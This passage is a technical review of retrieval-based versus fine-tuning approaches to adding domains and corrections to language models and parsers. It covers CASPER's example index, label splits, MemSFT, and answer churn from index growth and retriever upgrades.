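*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) treats the trustworthiness of each training token as an unknown quantity with an expected value γ between 0 and 1. The label gets a share γ of the training target, and other plausible tokens get the rest. This resembles distillation with the old model as the teacher, except that the mixture can vary from token to token. A team could set γ near 1 for examples marked as corrections and lower for unexplained conflicts.

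Xue and colleagues came closest to separating corrections from errors. They had a GPT model compare 35,000 fine-tuning items with related text from OLMo 2's pretraining data, and it classified 14.5% of the items as conflicting with that text. Outdated information was one of the kinds of conflict it checked for, but the paper reports only the total for all kinds. Neither they, Diao and colleagues, nor Clemente and colleagues tested whether a method could learn wanted corrections while resisting mistaken labels in the same data.

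When a team knows which examples are corrections, it can train on them at full strength and protect the model's other answers separately, for example with a KL penalty on unrelated inputs. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updates were most likely to corrupt popular facts, those with many links to other facts, and that protecting a small set of them reduced the damage. The correction may still be incomplete. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after one round of corrections with LoRA, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions on one benchmark. The paper's method reduced this to 1.3%.

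## Adding a domain through retrieved examples instead of fine-tuning

Most of the methods so far change a model's weights and then try to limit the damage. A team can instead keep the weights fixed and change a set of labelled examples that the model retrieves from. Pasupat and colleagues designed their parser, CASPER, to work this way. Developers add a domain by putting labelled requests from it into the index that the parser searches.

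### How CASPER uses its examples

CASPER handles a request in three steps:

1. A retriever searches about 16,000 labelled requests for the five most similar to the new one.
2. CASPER adds these five requests and their parses to the end of the new request, as plain text with separators.
3. A T5 model reads the whole string and writes the parse.

The retriever uses an encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the retriever ranks the stored requests by cosine similarity. Pasupat and colleagues used an existing encoder unchanged and trained only T5.

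T5 has to learn when to follow the examples and when to ignore them, so the researchers also showed it examples of little use during training. They drew five examples at random from the ranked list instead of always using the top five. For each draw, they took the first remaining entry about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on.

They also had to keep T5 from memorising the labels, because it might then ignore new ones in the index. In half of the training data, they replaced every label with a random number. For example, "create call" might become 42 and "contact" 39, in both the retrieved parses and the correct answer. The numbers changed from one training example to the next, so T5 had to copy them from the retrieved parses.

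Even without a new domain, retrieval slightly raised exact-match accuracy on the MTOP test set, from 85.1% for T5 alone to 85.5% for CASPER. But retrieved examples can also cause errors. For "Do you have any reminders for me?", the retriever found "do I have any reminders for today?", whose parse gives "I" as the person to remind. One version of CASPER then output "you" as that person, while T5 alone had correctly output "me".

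### A hundred examples added after training

In the main test, CASPER trained on ten domains and only then received 100 labelled examples of an eleventh, through its index. The table compares its scores with those of the ordinary T5 parser from the first section, averaged over the same five domains. The last column shows the parsers' scores when they also trained on the 100 examples.

| Parser | New domain, no training on it | Old domains, no training on the new one | New domain, trained on the 100 examples |
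|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T5 | 5.65% | 82.73% | 70.70% |
| CASPER | 43.90% | 83.87% | 72.74% |
| CASPER, trained on anonymised labels only | 53.79% | 79.22% | 63.06% |

The ordinary parser can't use the examples without training on them. Nearly all of its 5.65% comes from the calling domain. It scored 24.9% there because some reminder requests, such as "Delete reminder to call husband", already contain the calling intent. CASPER did far better with no change to its weights. Training it only on anonymised labels made it copy more, which helped with the new domain but lowered accuracy on the old ones.

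CASPER's results varied widely between domains. It scored 68.3% on events, 64.0% on alarms, 48.3% on calls, 30.7% on messages and 8.2% on music. The ordinary parser scored 48.3% on music after training on the same 100 music examples.

That training can be short. When Pasupat and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary parser for alarms, it overtook CASPER after processing 512 examples, which is four gradient steps with batches of 128.

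This fine-tuning eventually caused forgetting unless it included the old data. CASPER also needs the old data, because its index contains the old training examples, so its advantage over rehearsal is mainly convenience. Adding examples to the index takes effect immediately, and deleting them reverses the change. Several customers can also share one model while keeping separate indexes.

### Labels that split

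Pasupat and colleagues also tested a change of labels, working backwards from a finished dataset as Gaddy and colleagues had. They merged ten pairs of labels, such as "get event" and "get reminder", and trained the parsers on the merged labels. They then replaced CASPER's index with the original training data and tested the parsers on the original labels.

| Parser | Accuracy before the split | Accuracy after the split |
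|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T5 | 83.27% | 69.59% |
| CASPER | 84.52% | 81.21% |
| CASPER with a guiding tag | 83.89% | 81.56% |

The split changed the correct parse for roughly 17% of requests. The ordinary parser had no way to learn the new labels, but CASPER could copy them from its retrieved examples. CASPER added the guiding tag whenever one of those examples contained an affected label. T5 had been trained on extra data to follow the examples closely when this tag was present.

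Replacing the index avoids retraining, but the examples still have to be relabelled. The new index contained about 2,500 labels that the merged data lacked, and in a real update somebody would have to assign them. T5's weights also still favour the old labels, and without anonymised training data CASPER scored only 78.5% after the split. Pasupat and colleagues say that a drastic change, such as renaming several common labels at once, would still require retraining.

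### New domains in language models

Recent results on retrieval with large language models are mixed, even though these models can follow examples in a prompt without CASPER's special training.

*REIC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that closely resembles CASPER. It uses a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned to identify the intent of a customer-service message with the help of ten similar labelled messages. When the model was trained on both of the company's business lines, its accuracy on the line for devices and digital products was about 57%. When it was trained only on the other line and device intents were supplied only through retrieval, accuracy was 28.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same retrieval but no fine-tuning, scored 38.9%. This was a harder test than adding one domain to ten, because the device line had over 800 combinations of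 intents and the other line only about 70.

Retrieval worked even worse for biology. *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapted Qwen3-14B using 500,000 examples of tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. The general score below averages five benchmarks, including mathematics and instruction following.

| Method | Biology score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6 | 83.2 |
| Retrieval of 50 examples | 12.2 | – |
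| LoRA | 32.1 | 73.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Separate trained memory | 42.9 | 83.6 |

The retriever was BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Shared words may not predict well which DNA sequences behave alike, so a specialised retriever might do better.

The last row is a compromise between retrieval and fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a second model, with eight billion parameters, on the biology examples. Its training targets combined the correct next tokens with the predictions of a retriever that looks up similar passages token by token. The original model stays frozen, and the system mixes the two models' probabilities for each token:

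p(token) = (1 − λ) p_original(token) + λ p_memory(token)

A small router network sets λ at each step. In one answer about the speed of seismic waves, λ averaged 0.99 for the predicted numbers and 0.20 for ordinary function words. Fixing λ at 0.7 lowered the biology score to 29.7 and the general score to 44.3. This method prevents forgetting much as a separate branch does in an image classifier, but it requires training another large model and running both for every token.

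Retrieval also did little to improve accuracy on medical exam questions. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3, a general four-billion-parameter model, with MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine. Gemma got 46.4% of 1,273 questions right, or 47.3% with three retrieved passages in the prompt. MedGemma got 53.3% without retrieval and 51.4% with it. Neither change was statistically significant. The passages came from explanations of other exam questions, and many of the test questions call for a diagnosis rather than a fact, so retrieval may help more with other material or larger models.

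### Churn from an edited index

Pasupat and colleagues state that CASPER reduces model churn because developers can control the parser without fine-tuning it, but they did not measure the reduction. The old-domain scores of 82.73% and 83.87% come from two different parsers, so they don't show how many of CASPER's answers changed when the 100 examples went into its index.

There is still good reason to expect little churn from a small edit. If the weights stay the same and the parser always gives the same output for the same input, an answer can change only when the retrieved examples or their order change. So

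churn ≤ share of requests whose retrieved examples change

A hundred new alarm examples can't affect a request for a song unless at least one is among the five examples retrieved for that request. Developers can calculate the share of requests that would retrieve a new example before launch by running only the retriever, without labels. Fine-tuning can't guarantee that other requests will be unaffected, because it can change weights that every request depends on.

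The limit is less reassuring when many retrieved texts change. In Buskila's experiment, adding passages to Gemma's prompts corrected 156 answers and broke 145. Switching from Gemma to MedGemma broke almost the same number, 144, but corrected 231. Random sampling explains little of these changes, since each setup gave consistent answers over 99% of the time when Buskila repeated the questions.

Turning retrieval on changes nearly every prompt, whereas a growing index changes only some of them. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested the effect of growth by expanding an index of web pages from one part to seven. A DeepSeek model answered 400 questions twice with each index, using eight retrieved documents per question. Ning then subtracted the model's ordinary variation:

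excess churn = disagreement between indexes − disagreement between repeated runs

The answers differed in meaning 21.125% of the time between the small and large indexes and 10.875% of the time between repeated runs, so excess churn was 10.25 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. For example, the model said Darth Vader's ship was the Devastator in both runs with the small index and the Executor in both runs with the large one.

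Forty questions had a stable change of this kind, where both answers from one index agreed with each other but not with those from the other index. In 35 of these cases, none of the four answers matched the reference answer, so the change didn't affect the accuracy score. On 200 trivia questions, excess churn was only 2.1 points. Both tests involved a much larger change than adding 100 examples to 16,000. On average, the two indexes had only about one of eight retrieved documents in common.

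*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reports that models with retrieval, like fine-tuned ones, lost accuracy on questions outside the new domain after exposure to material from it.

### Replacing the retriever

Switching to a better retriever can also change the retrieved examples for any request, even if the index and the model stay the same. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured the resulting negative flips by replacing BM25 with three newer retrievers. Two, BGE and E5, compare embeddings as CASPER does. The third, SPLADE, learns how much weight to give each word.

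They used three public collections of questions and passages. A retriever succeeds on a question if its top results include at least one passage that annotators marked as relevant. The table shows the results for E5. The first four columns of figures are counts of questions, based on the top ten results, and the flip rates are the lost questions as a share of BM25's successes.

| Collection | BM25 succeeds | E5 succeeds | Gained | Lost | Negative flips, top ten | Negative flips, top result only |
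|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 1,600 | 2,959 | 1,422 | 63 | 3.9% | 28.6% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 6,484 | 7,073 | 745 | 156 | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| FiQA (finance) | 306 | 433 | 165 | 38 | 12.4% | 23.0% |

All three new retrievers succeeded on more questions than BM25 in every collection and at all five depths tested, from the top result to the top 50. In every case, though, each also failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. When only the top result counted, they lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes. Some losses may not be real, because a new retriever can find a relevant passage that no annotator marked. The count may also miss losses on questions that need several passages, as HotpotQA questions usually do. When Irankhah and Arif required all the marked passages to be in the top ten, the flip rate on HotpotQA rose from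 about 2% to between 12% and 17%.

A team can avoid many of these flips by combining the old and new rankings. One method gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two. A passage ranked tenth by both retrievers scores 0.029, while one ranked first by one retriever and missing from the other list scores 0.016. With BGE on Natural Questions, this method reduced the losses from 97 to 23 but also the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On HotpotQA, losses fell from 143 to 24 and the net gain rose from 604 to 677. Keeping both top-ten lists in full prevents every flip of this kind but can double the text the model must read.

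A lost passage matters to users only if it changes the answer. Irankhah and Arif gave the HotpotQA passages to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that always chose the most probable next token. Across the three new retrievers there were 424 negative flips. In most of them, the model had already answered wrongly with BM25's passages, so the flip did no further harm. The model had answered correctly in 79 cases, and 76 of those answers (18% of all the flips) became wrong.

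In 424 cases where both the old and the new retriever had found a relevant passage, 20 right answers still became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right. Counting retrieval flips would miss these changes, so a team that upgrades its retriever also has to compare the model's final answers.
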